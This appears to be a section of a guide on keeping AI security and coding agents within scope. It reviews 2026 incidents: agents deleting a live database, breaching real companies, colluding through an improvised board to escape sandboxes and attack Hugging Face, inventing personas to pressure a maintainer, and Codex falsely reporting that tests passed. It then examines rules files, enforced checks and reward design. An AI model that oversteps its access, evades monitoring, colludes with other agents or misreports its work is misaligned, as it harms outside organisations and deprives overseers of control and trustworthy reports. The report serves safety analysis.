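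In 2026 several organisations described agents that had gone beyond their scope. Such reports can show that a failure happens and which safeguards didn't stop it, but not how often it happens, because few people write up uneventful runs and some failures go unnoticed. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, but an agent that opens a file it had no reason to read may leave no visible sign. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly says in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the first two disclosures by AI developers don't establish an industry pattern, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

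### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. It deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in a single request to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems, as founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The deletion took nine seconds, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

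The agent tried to fix a problem with login details by deleting a storage volume. According to a summary of the case on bubbles.town, it used an access token from a file unrelated to the job. The token was meant for managing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting live storage and didn't ask for confirmation. Railway kept the backups on the same volume. PocketOS had therefore left the token where the agent could read it, and Railway had given it more access than managing domains required. Railway later helped recover the data and changed its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

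Crane asked the agent to explain its actions and calls its answer a confession. A model writes such an answer by reviewing the record, much as an outsider would, so the answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

This case is the closest to patching of those here, because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. An agent that couldn't log in to the tour site's test copy might likewise find the live server's password in a settings file and use it.

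### Three organisations breached during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

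In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually noted in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

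In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company had no connection with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than of the models. A disclosure by OpenAI (2026) on 4 August provides good support for this view. As in Anthropic's incidents, an OpenAI model in a test run by Irregular was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. When models from two developers make the same mistake in the same faulty environment, the environment is probably a large part of the cause.

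But a faulty environment doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going. Anthropic says the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge, yet its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the research model, its newest, stopped, but acknowledges that three different scenarios are not a controlled comparison.

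Anthropic found these six in a review of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That ratio isn't a useful failure rate because it counts only successful break-ins at real organisations, and Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had both the faulty connection and a target that the agent couldn't reach. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

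### The attack on Hugging Face

That incident began in ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access and did not intend the agents to communicate with each other. The agents could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

From 8 July, agents got around both limits. They exchanged findings on an improvised message board and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

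Some agents' reasoning shows that they had recognised a limit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused because its task concerned the exercise and not Hugging Face. It continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation, although an agent on a different task has no power to widen another's scope. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that compliance dropped when an order seemed to come from an executive. Other agents refused to take part.

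OpenAI's own mistakes began well before July:

- It gave many agents the same Artifactory login, which let them leave notes for each other without exploiting anything.
- It didn't run the monitors that it used on many other workloads. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.
- A team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
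- It included tasks that may have had no solution, and gave agents no good way to give up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

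OpenAI's account also changed. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and they spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept it. In July, OpenAI had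 described the agents as looking for the test's solutions, but in its August post it agreed that most of them already had the answer. The days of intrusion gained the agents no points, because they were trying to get past a check on how they had obtained the answer, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI was harsher on its models than Anthropic was when assessing its own incidents. The difference seems justified because OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open.

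### Misconfigured tasks and broken rules

In a misconfigured task, the agent has false information, or access that the operator didn't intend, so it can follow every instruction and still do harm. This differs from breaking a rule, where the agent has enough information to see that a limit applies and goes past it anyway. Correcting the prompt or the network fixes a misconfigured task, but an agent that ignores limits may ignore the corrected ones too.

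Most of these cases had more than one cause.

| Case | Unclear scope | Known limit broken | Excessive permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Probably not, since the job was in staging | Not established | Yes, a token that could delete live data |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes, later in all four runs | Yes, internet access |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, internet access |
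| Anthropic, research model | Yes | No, it stopped | Yes, internet access |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Partly | Yes, by at least some agents | Yes, a shared login |

The entry for Opus 4.7 is debatable because no written rule prohibited attacks on real companies. But the model's permission to attack depended on the claim that everything was simulated, and by its own reasoning that claim was false. Anthropic points out that security exercises often include realistic targets. This is a fair defence of the early part of each run, but a poor one of what the model did after concluding that the company was real.

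The entries in the third column are based on what the models wrote while they worked. In July the UK's AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI counts out-of-scope and forbidden actions as cheating if the agent uses them as shortcuts to its goal. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and didn't reliably admit it when asked. So an agent may have had the information to recognise a limit even if its reasoning never mentions one.

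In nearly all of these cases the agent was stuck because it couldn't log in, couldn't reach its target, or had a task that nobody had solved. Security work often puts agents in that position, for example when a password is missing or a test keeps failing. Case reports leave out agents that got stuck and stopped, so the pattern could be misleading. OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison. Unsolved tasks were only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks on the message board, though some of that gap may be because agents spent longer on the unsolved tasks.

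### Ten runs out of 122

Between 25 and 28 July, seven models attempted a capture-the-flag challenge on practice networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. It also includes the total number of runs, and the split of runs below is calculated from its totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
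| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on somebody being alert.

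AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. It contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers.

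The 8% is a count from one unusual experiment, and the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's single out-of-scope run involved an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, so the run might have gone differently if that agent had not run first. The other five models had no out-of-scope runs, but that is also weak evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went out of scope in one run in five would have a 13% chance of staying in scope for all nine.

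AISI's 8% is not comparable with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, and every agent in its test had internet access.

In its reply to AISI, OpenAI says the prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but gave no rules for using the internet. A person would probably read the list of permitted targets as complete. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders anyway, which casts some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in Anthropic's own tests. AISI also hadn't told agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

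AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. OpenAI stresses that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment, and says it will review how it agrees scope, internet access and stopping conditions with outside testers.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI has since tested for this behaviour deliberately, in a setting where no outsider could be hurt. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's system card for Astra (its safety report on the model) also describes outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks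 on open-source maintainers and created fake identities.

OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models the other way round. In figures quoted by Socket, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI's safety training removes particular bad behaviours without fixing the underlying problem. It cites an earlier AISI evaluation in which Astra took malicious actions in up to 12% of simulated runs when the scope was unclear about internet use.

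That explanation is plausible, but the two organisations may also have tested different versions of Astra, and they set it different tasks. Whatever the reason, the 0% result doesn't hold in both settings. OpenAI accepted the general point on 9 September, when it added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Neither AISI's July runs nor its simulations measure how often agents exceed a task's limits in ordinary use. Most organisations run agents with the developer's safeguards on, and few ask them to break into a network. OpenAI reported in an August post that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. But safeguards against cyberattacks may do little to prevent damage from ordinary commands.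 The PocketOS agent was a commercial product doing a routine job, and it needed only a token left in a file to cause damage.

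## What guidance and training for agents need to cover

PocketOS could have written "use only the credentials supplied for this task" in the agent's instructions, and the model's developer could have trained the model to stop when it lacks access. Either measure would have made the deletion of the database less likely. PocketOS could also have kept the token out of the agent's reach, which would have made the deletion impossible by that route.

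### Instructions, training and enforced checks

The tour site's rule that nobody deploys before the regression tests pass could take any of these forms. As an instruction, it would be a line in the prompt or in a rules file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness gives the model at the start of every session. A longer procedure can go in a skill, a document that the agent opens only when it seems relevant. The agency can change either quickly, but the agent may misread the rule, forget it or never open the document.

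Training changes the model itself. A developer gives the model examples of agents that run the tests first, or rewards it for running them first. The habit then takes up no space in the prompt. However, few agencies can train a model, and nobody can inspect the trained model to confirm that it has the habit.

An enforced check is code that runs regardless of what the model decides. For example, the deploy command could run only if the test program's log shows that this exact version passed. This works for rules that a program can check, such as "run the tests before deploying", but not for rules like "fix the cause and not the symptom".

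Developers often write an instruction where they may have wanted an enforced check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a developer can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by denying that command, but no built-in setting can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the software would have to recognise a secret. Both rules look the same in the file, and the developer gets no sign of which one needs a separate control. The share would be higher if Yan had counted checks that teams can code themselves, such as a program that scans each commit for passwords.

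### What the published guidance covers

Much of the recent guidance on agents is about protecting them from attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, recommends controls for the model, the harness, the tools and the system around them. One of the main risks it covers is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads.

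This matters for security work because a patching agent is an attractive target. The brief includes developer Simon Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent that triages flaws on the tour site could easily have all three, since it might be able to open the pupil lists, read bug reports from strangers and use the internet. Cutting off its internet access during triage would remove the third.

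The brief also recommends asking for a person's confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that people who click through every request provide only an illusion of oversight. It has one short item on agents that do security work themselves, which lists uses such as vulnerability scanning and root cause analysis but doesn't explain how to do them well. The Frontier Model Forum considers measuring agents' reliability on sensitive tasks an open problem, even when no attacker is involved. Its notes also refer to OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, published in December 2025, and to NIST's inquiry into the security of AI agents, to which the Princeton researchers replied. Both are also mainly about securing agents.

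Other guidance is about writing code. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide, OpenSSF (2025), contains sample instructions to paste into a code assistant, such as using parameterised database queries and keeping passwords out of the code. In *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain that the guide is needed because models learned from vast amounts of code, much of it insecure. The guide is based on expert opinion and earlier research, and it was published in August 2025, before the models in the newest experiments came out.

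Some of its advice is sensible for any procedure. It recommends short, specific instructions, and warns that irrelevant ones can lead a model to write incorrect code to defend against attacks that can't happen. It also advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, because some experiments found that this didn't help or made results worse.

One of the sample instructions would be a mistake in a security procedure, though. Under it, the assistant would "run or simulate the use of tools" such as the scanner CodeQL, and revise the code until it passes all the simulated scans. A simulated scan is the model's prediction of what the scanner would report. If the agent recorded that prediction as a scan, the agency would have a record of a scan that never took place.

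Project CodeGuard is a set of security rules for coding agents that Cisco released in October 2025 and gave to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, in February 2026. According to *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI* (Santos, 2026), some rules are always active, such as the ban on passwords in code, while others are skills that the agent opens when needed, including some for threat modelling. The project also converts each rule into the formats that different agents use.

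A team could therefore use these sources to assemble decent instructions for writing code and a good list of controls for the agent's environment. It would find much less guidance on how an agent should judge whether a patch is complete, or what the agent should do when it can't carry out a required step.

### Reminders compared with specific rules

A sentence reminding an agent about security does little to make its code more secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of feature requests from real Python projects that scores code on whether it works and whether it is secure. Agents still struggled to write secure code after a general reminder. More detailed guidance about the likely types of flaw slightly increased the number of secure solutions, but fewer solutions worked. Some code that had been correct and secure became incorrect, perhaps because the agents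 concentrated on the risk and neglected the feature.

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) measured how specific guidance has to be. The researchers gave Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code short Python tasks that each invite a particular type of flaw. All three agents ran on Qwen3.6, a small open model. The table shows how often the agents wrote code that worked but contained the flaw.

| Guidance in the prompt | Runs with working but vulnerable code |
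|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| Relevant principle rewritten for this class of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for this exact task | 6.9% |
| Description of the correct fix | 8.1% |

Only the last three rows differ from the first by more than chance could easily explain. The published principles directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27 tasks, so the agents mostly had the right advice and didn't apply it. For the tour site, "enforce access controls" is probably too general. A more specific instruction is "When code looks up a booking by a number from the request, check who owns it", which specifies where to look and what to do. Guidance for the exact task works better still, but its writer must already know the flaw.

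In *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, Bartlett reports a larger benefit from general rules. Bartlett, who works at Cisco, tested 22 CodeGuard rules on 2,717 prompts with GPT-5. One version of the agent could look up the rules for the topic at hand, and the other could not. Static analysers found 415 problems in the code written without the rules and 264 in the code written with them, a fall of 36%.

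These results may not conflict. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, there were also about 15% fewer vulnerable runs with the relevant OWASP principles, but the set of tasks was too small to rule out chance. The measures also differ, and a static analyser's warning is weaker evidence of a flaw than a failed security test.

Bartlett didn't test whether the code still worked, and one of the published examples shows why this is a problem. The prompt asked for code that unpacks data from a web request. Without the rules, the agent used Python's pickle format, which lets an attacker hide code in the data. With the rules, it used the safer JSON format. But if the program that sends the data still uses pickle, the new code will reject every request. A static analyser counts the switch to JSON as an improvement whether or not the sender still uses pickle.

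### Rules tested on the agent that uses them

Guo and colleagues later automated the rewriting with a system called PRECEPT, which starts from published principles, runs an agent on practice tasks and revises the principles after each batch of failures. A revised principle can state when it applies, what check must hold and what behaviour must remain allowed. Stating the allowed behaviour guards against code that is secure only because it refuses valid requests.

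One principle concerned redirects, where a site sends the user to another address. The published version didn't specify a situation or a check, and the agent's code redirected users to any address. After some revisions, the code checked the address but still accepted addresses starting with two slashes, which lead to outside sites, so the check needed another revision. PRECEPT keeps a revision only if fresh runs suggest that it helps and the share of working code isn't clearly more than three percentage points below the agent's share without any rules.

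On new tasks, the share of runs that produced working, secure code rose from 37–42% to 48–51%, depending on the agent. The share that produced working code did not fall. The paper's headline figure, that at least 97% of working code was secure, is correct, but only about half of the runs produced working code.

Even rules tested this way can cause bugs. One told the agent to fill in templates with a particular Python function. Some web templates mark a name with double braces, which the function interprets differently, so the agent's page greeted the user as "{Alice}". When the agent opened this rule, 72% of runs failed their functional tests, compared with 33% of other runs. The rule was meant for a different type of flaw, but its description of where it applied was too broad.

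The method also didn't carry over to whole projects. On SusVibes, Codex wrote working and secure code in 6.9% of runs, both without guidance and with rules developed on similar projects. Guo and colleagues looked at 30 tasks where the code worked but was still insecure. About half required knowledge of how the particular project enforces security. In 10 of the 30, Codex never opened the rule documents, and in most of the others it didn't return to them after its first edit. While the rules were being developed, a typical project task took 108 tool calls, compared with 9 for the short tasks, so the agent made most of its edits long after it had last read a rule.

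This is a good reason to give an agent each rule at the step where it applies. Giving agents a procedure one step at a time raised compliance on business tasks. It might help here too, although nobody seems to have tried it on SusVibes.

Agents also don't retain lessons between sessions. When shown a failing security test, the three agents fixed the flaw 86% of the time. In a new session, they wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, almost as often as agents that had never seen it. None saved a note about the fix without being asked. When asked, they usually wrote one, and these notes cut repeats on close variants of the task from about 37% to 14%. The notes helped less on other tasks with the same type of flaw, because nearly half were specific to the original task's functions or fields. NIST's framework recommends that organisations look for root causes so that mistakes don't recur,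 and an agent will do this only if its procedure includes a place to record the lesson.

Better instructions can also work alongside a better harness. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports at least one vulnerability in 91% of the deployed applications it examined, all built mainly by prompting AI. The most effective remedies it tested were a harness hardened for security and prompts that asked for production-ready software.

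### A rules file that broke working code

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a one-page rules file of the kind many teams use. Four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, added features to small web applications with and without the file. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked.

Three of the agents scored almost the same either way, but Codex fell from passing 99.0% of the hidden tests to 67.7%. The cause was a rule requiring an idempotency key, a unique code that stops the server from carrying out a request twice, on any request a client might repeat, such as a payment. Another rule required the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, so Codex demanded the key on routes where the task hadn't mentioned one. The application then rejected the hidden tests' ordinary requests, which had no key.

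The file also told agents to implement exactly what each task asked, and the other three agents gave that line priority. Codex's reading is defensible, and Dhuri accepts that the idempotency rule could be clearer. But a team that tested the file only with Claude Code would not have found the problem. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Codex's own tests had passed because it wrote them based on the same reading.

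The file's security benefit is unknown because the agents made none of the mistakes that the experiment checked for, even without the file. For Claude Code, the file added about three cents to the cost of a three-step task, and a neutral file of the same length added slightly more. Dhuri also cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which such files led agents to explore more and raised costs without clearly improving task success.

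The experiment also included an enforced check, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a practice service. One agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, attempted such requests in 5 of the 90 steps behind the filter, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The filter blocked them all. With a neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a script error, the rules file never ran without the filter, so the experiment doesn't show how well the file would have worked alone. Dhuri had listed every forbidden request in advance, so the filter could be expected to block them all, but a team can't list the requests that would break a limit it hasn't thought of.

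### Rewards that teach the wrong patch

Developers often train coding models on attempts that pass a test. Le and colleagues warn that if the test only replays the proof of concept, models will also be trained on patches that hide the crash without fixing the flaw.

In one common training method, the model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the group average. Suppose that in ten attempts on the tour site, six block only booking 518, two check who owns the booking, and two fail to stop the attack.

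| Attempt | Number | Adjustment if the test replays only booking 518 | Adjustment if it also tries booking 519 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only booking 518 | 6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Checks the owner | 2 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Fails to stop the attack | 2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

With the weak test, eight attempts earn a reward of 1, and the average reward is 0.8. Training reinforces each bad patch as much as each good one, and there are three times as many bad ones. With the stronger test, only the good patches earn a reward, so the average drops to 0.2 and training makes the bad patches less likely.

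Patches written by real models would provide plenty of bad examples. Le and colleagues found that a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the proof-of-concept exploit failed the developers' tests.

Faults in the harness can cause agents to learn other bad habits. If an agent finds the official fix online and gets a reward for copying it, training encourages it to search for answers. If it writes a good patch and its own tests, but the grading program fails because those tests conflict with the grader's, training discourages it from writing tests. Le and colleagues argue that such cases do disproportionate harm because they bias training in a consistent direction. They didn't train a model to measure the effect, so this is still a prediction, though a well-founded one.

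A stronger test also makes rewards rarer. If a model fixes the real cause in 2% of attempts and training gives it eight attempts per flaw, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%. For the other 85% of flaws, every attempt gets the same reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

*SecureVibe* (2026) describes a way around this, which is to train a model on examples of planning for security, writing code and testing it, then continue with rewards from running the code or with hints. The hints helped most when the model was too weak to learn from results alone. On BaxBench, a test of web application backends, the share of code that both worked and was secure rose by 6.9 percentage points. On SusVibes, security rose by 11.5 points and the share of working code by 13.6. Practice in planning and testing helped more than additional coding examples.

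These gains on SusVibes are larger than those from any written guidance described here, and the training didn't make the model's code work less often. But the training was for writing new features. No published study appears to have trained one copy of a model to stop the PoC and another to pass stronger tests, and then compared their patches.

Rewards that depend only on whether the patch passes don't teach an agent to follow the rest of the procedure. If the patch passes, an agent that skipped the backup gets the same reward as one that made it. A developer would have to reward the steps too, and confirm them with evidence from the harness, the software that runs the agent, because rewarding the agent for writing "backup completed" would only teach it to write those words.

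### Requirements for each step

The table applies these findings to the seven steps of the tour site's procedure. E marks an entry supported by a test or an incident, and J marks one based on judgement. An E means somebody has observed the problem or used the test, but it doesn't mean that meeting the requirement is known to prevent failures.

| Step | What the agent must know | Evidence it must leave | When it must stop or ask | How to test the step |
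|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The systems, data and contractors involved, including any that the code doesn't mention (J) | The diagram, the assumptions and who confirmed them (J) | Part of the system has no known owner, or a document won't open (J) | Applications with planted flaws, over several runs (E) |
| Scan | Every folder, endpoint and library to cover (E) | The scanner's own log, including anything it skipped (J) | A scan fails or covers less than planned (J) | Repeated scans of code with known flaws (E) |
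| Triage | Who can reach the system, the severity scale and the deadlines (J) | The result of a PoC, or the reason there isn't one (J) | A fact in doubt would change the deadline (J) | Real flaws mixed with false alarms, and severity compared with the maintainers' ratings (E) |
| Patch | The cause, the intended behaviour and how to build the program (E) | The cause, the other places checked and a new test (J) | The fix would change what legitimate users can do, or the cause is out of scope (J) | Related attacks and hidden developers' tests (E) |
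| Verify | Which checks are required and what counts as a pass (J) | Raw output for the exact version tested (E) | A check fails, gives mixed results or doesn't exist (J) | Bad patches that stop only the PoC, which the agent should reject (J) |
| Deploy | Every running copy, and how to restore the old version (J) | The backup, and the version running after the restart (J) | Access is missing, or a credential belongs to another job (E) | A practice server with a second copy and a stray token (J) |
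| Report | Who needs the record, and what must stay secret (J) | Steps that were skipped or failed, and the lesson for later work (E) | The record and the server disagree (J) | Each claim compared with the logs and the server (E) |

Nearly all the stopping conditions are based on judgement, because few tests give an agent credit for stopping at the right moment. Written rules may not be enough. In Dhuri's practice tasks, agents asked a person before a destructive action in 8 of 15 runs with the rules file and 11 of 15 without it. There were too few runs to show that the file made agents less likely to ask, but there is no sign that it helped.

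Stating the scope seems worthwhile. Yan cites earlier research in which removing one sentence about scope raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. The harness should also block the rest of the internet, because Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even though its prompt named the permitted networks.

The columns also need different methods. Most of what the agent must know belongs in instructions, because it differs between systems and changes often. The harness should collect as much of the evidence as possible, since agents have recorded upgrades that never happened. The agency can enforce clear stopping conditions by withholding a credential or requiring an approval code. It has to rely on instructions and training for the others, such as when a fix would lock out the wrong people.

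### The patching step in detail

For the tour site's download flaw, the agent needs a general rule as well as the fact that booking 518 leaks a pupil list. In the form that Guo and colleagues use, the rule would cover the situation, the check and the behaviour to preserve. It would say that when code uses a number from the request to look up a booking, a pupil list or an upload, the code must confirm that the logged-in teacher owns the booking before it shows, changes or deletes anything. Staff must still be able to open every booking, and a teacher who takes over a booking must be able to download its list.

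The evidence for this form is fairly good on short tasks and weak on whole projects. Someone who knows the site has to supply the part about staff and takeovers, because the code may not contain it. The agent also needs instructions for building and testing the site. In tests by Le and colleagues, such instructions mostly helped agents stop the known crash. They are therefore necessary on difficult projects, but they don't ensure that a patch is correct.

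The agent should leave a short note that states the cause, identifies the line of code responsible, and lists the other places it checked for the same mistake. On this site, the list should include the edit and delete pages, so that a reviewer can easily see if either is missing. No experiment has tested whether writing the list makes agents more thorough.

The agent should also write a new test, which the harness runs on both versions of the site. The test must fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. If it passes on both, it doesn't detect the flaw. This rule is easy to enforce but insufficient, because a test that requests only booking 518 would satisfy it. Codex's false reports in Dhuri's experiment illustrate the risk of relying on tests that the agent wrote from its own reading of the task.

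The agent should stop if the PoC doesn't work on the unpatched site, because a later failure of the PoC wouldn't show that the patch works. It should also stop if the flaw is in the contractor's backup software, which it has no authority to change. If the only quick fix is to turn off all downloads, the agent should stop and let somebody at the agency decide whether that is acceptable in the middle of term, and the record should call it a mitigation. The agent also needs a limit on attempts and permission to report that it couldn't find a fix, which OpenAI's agents lacked before the Hugging Face attack.

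These stopping rules are judgements, but the tests for the patch are better supported. A tester should replay the PoC, try related attacks, run the old tests, and then run hidden tests of how the site should behave. The number of replays needed depends on how reliably the PoC works. If it crashes the unpatched program in 30% of runs, a useless patch has a 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% chance of passing ten runs. If it crashes the program in only 10% of runs, that chance is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, and the tester needs 29 runs to bring it below 5%.

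The test set should include a few flaws that the agent ought not to patch, such as one in the contractor's software, and a clear request for help should count as a success on these. It should also repeat the same flaw several times with differently worded tickets, because rewording alone changed what agents did in the Princeton tests. The agency can let the agent use some of the related attacks while it works, but should keep others back for the final score. Otherwise the agent may learn to write patches that stop only the attacks it has seen, like the patch for booking 518.
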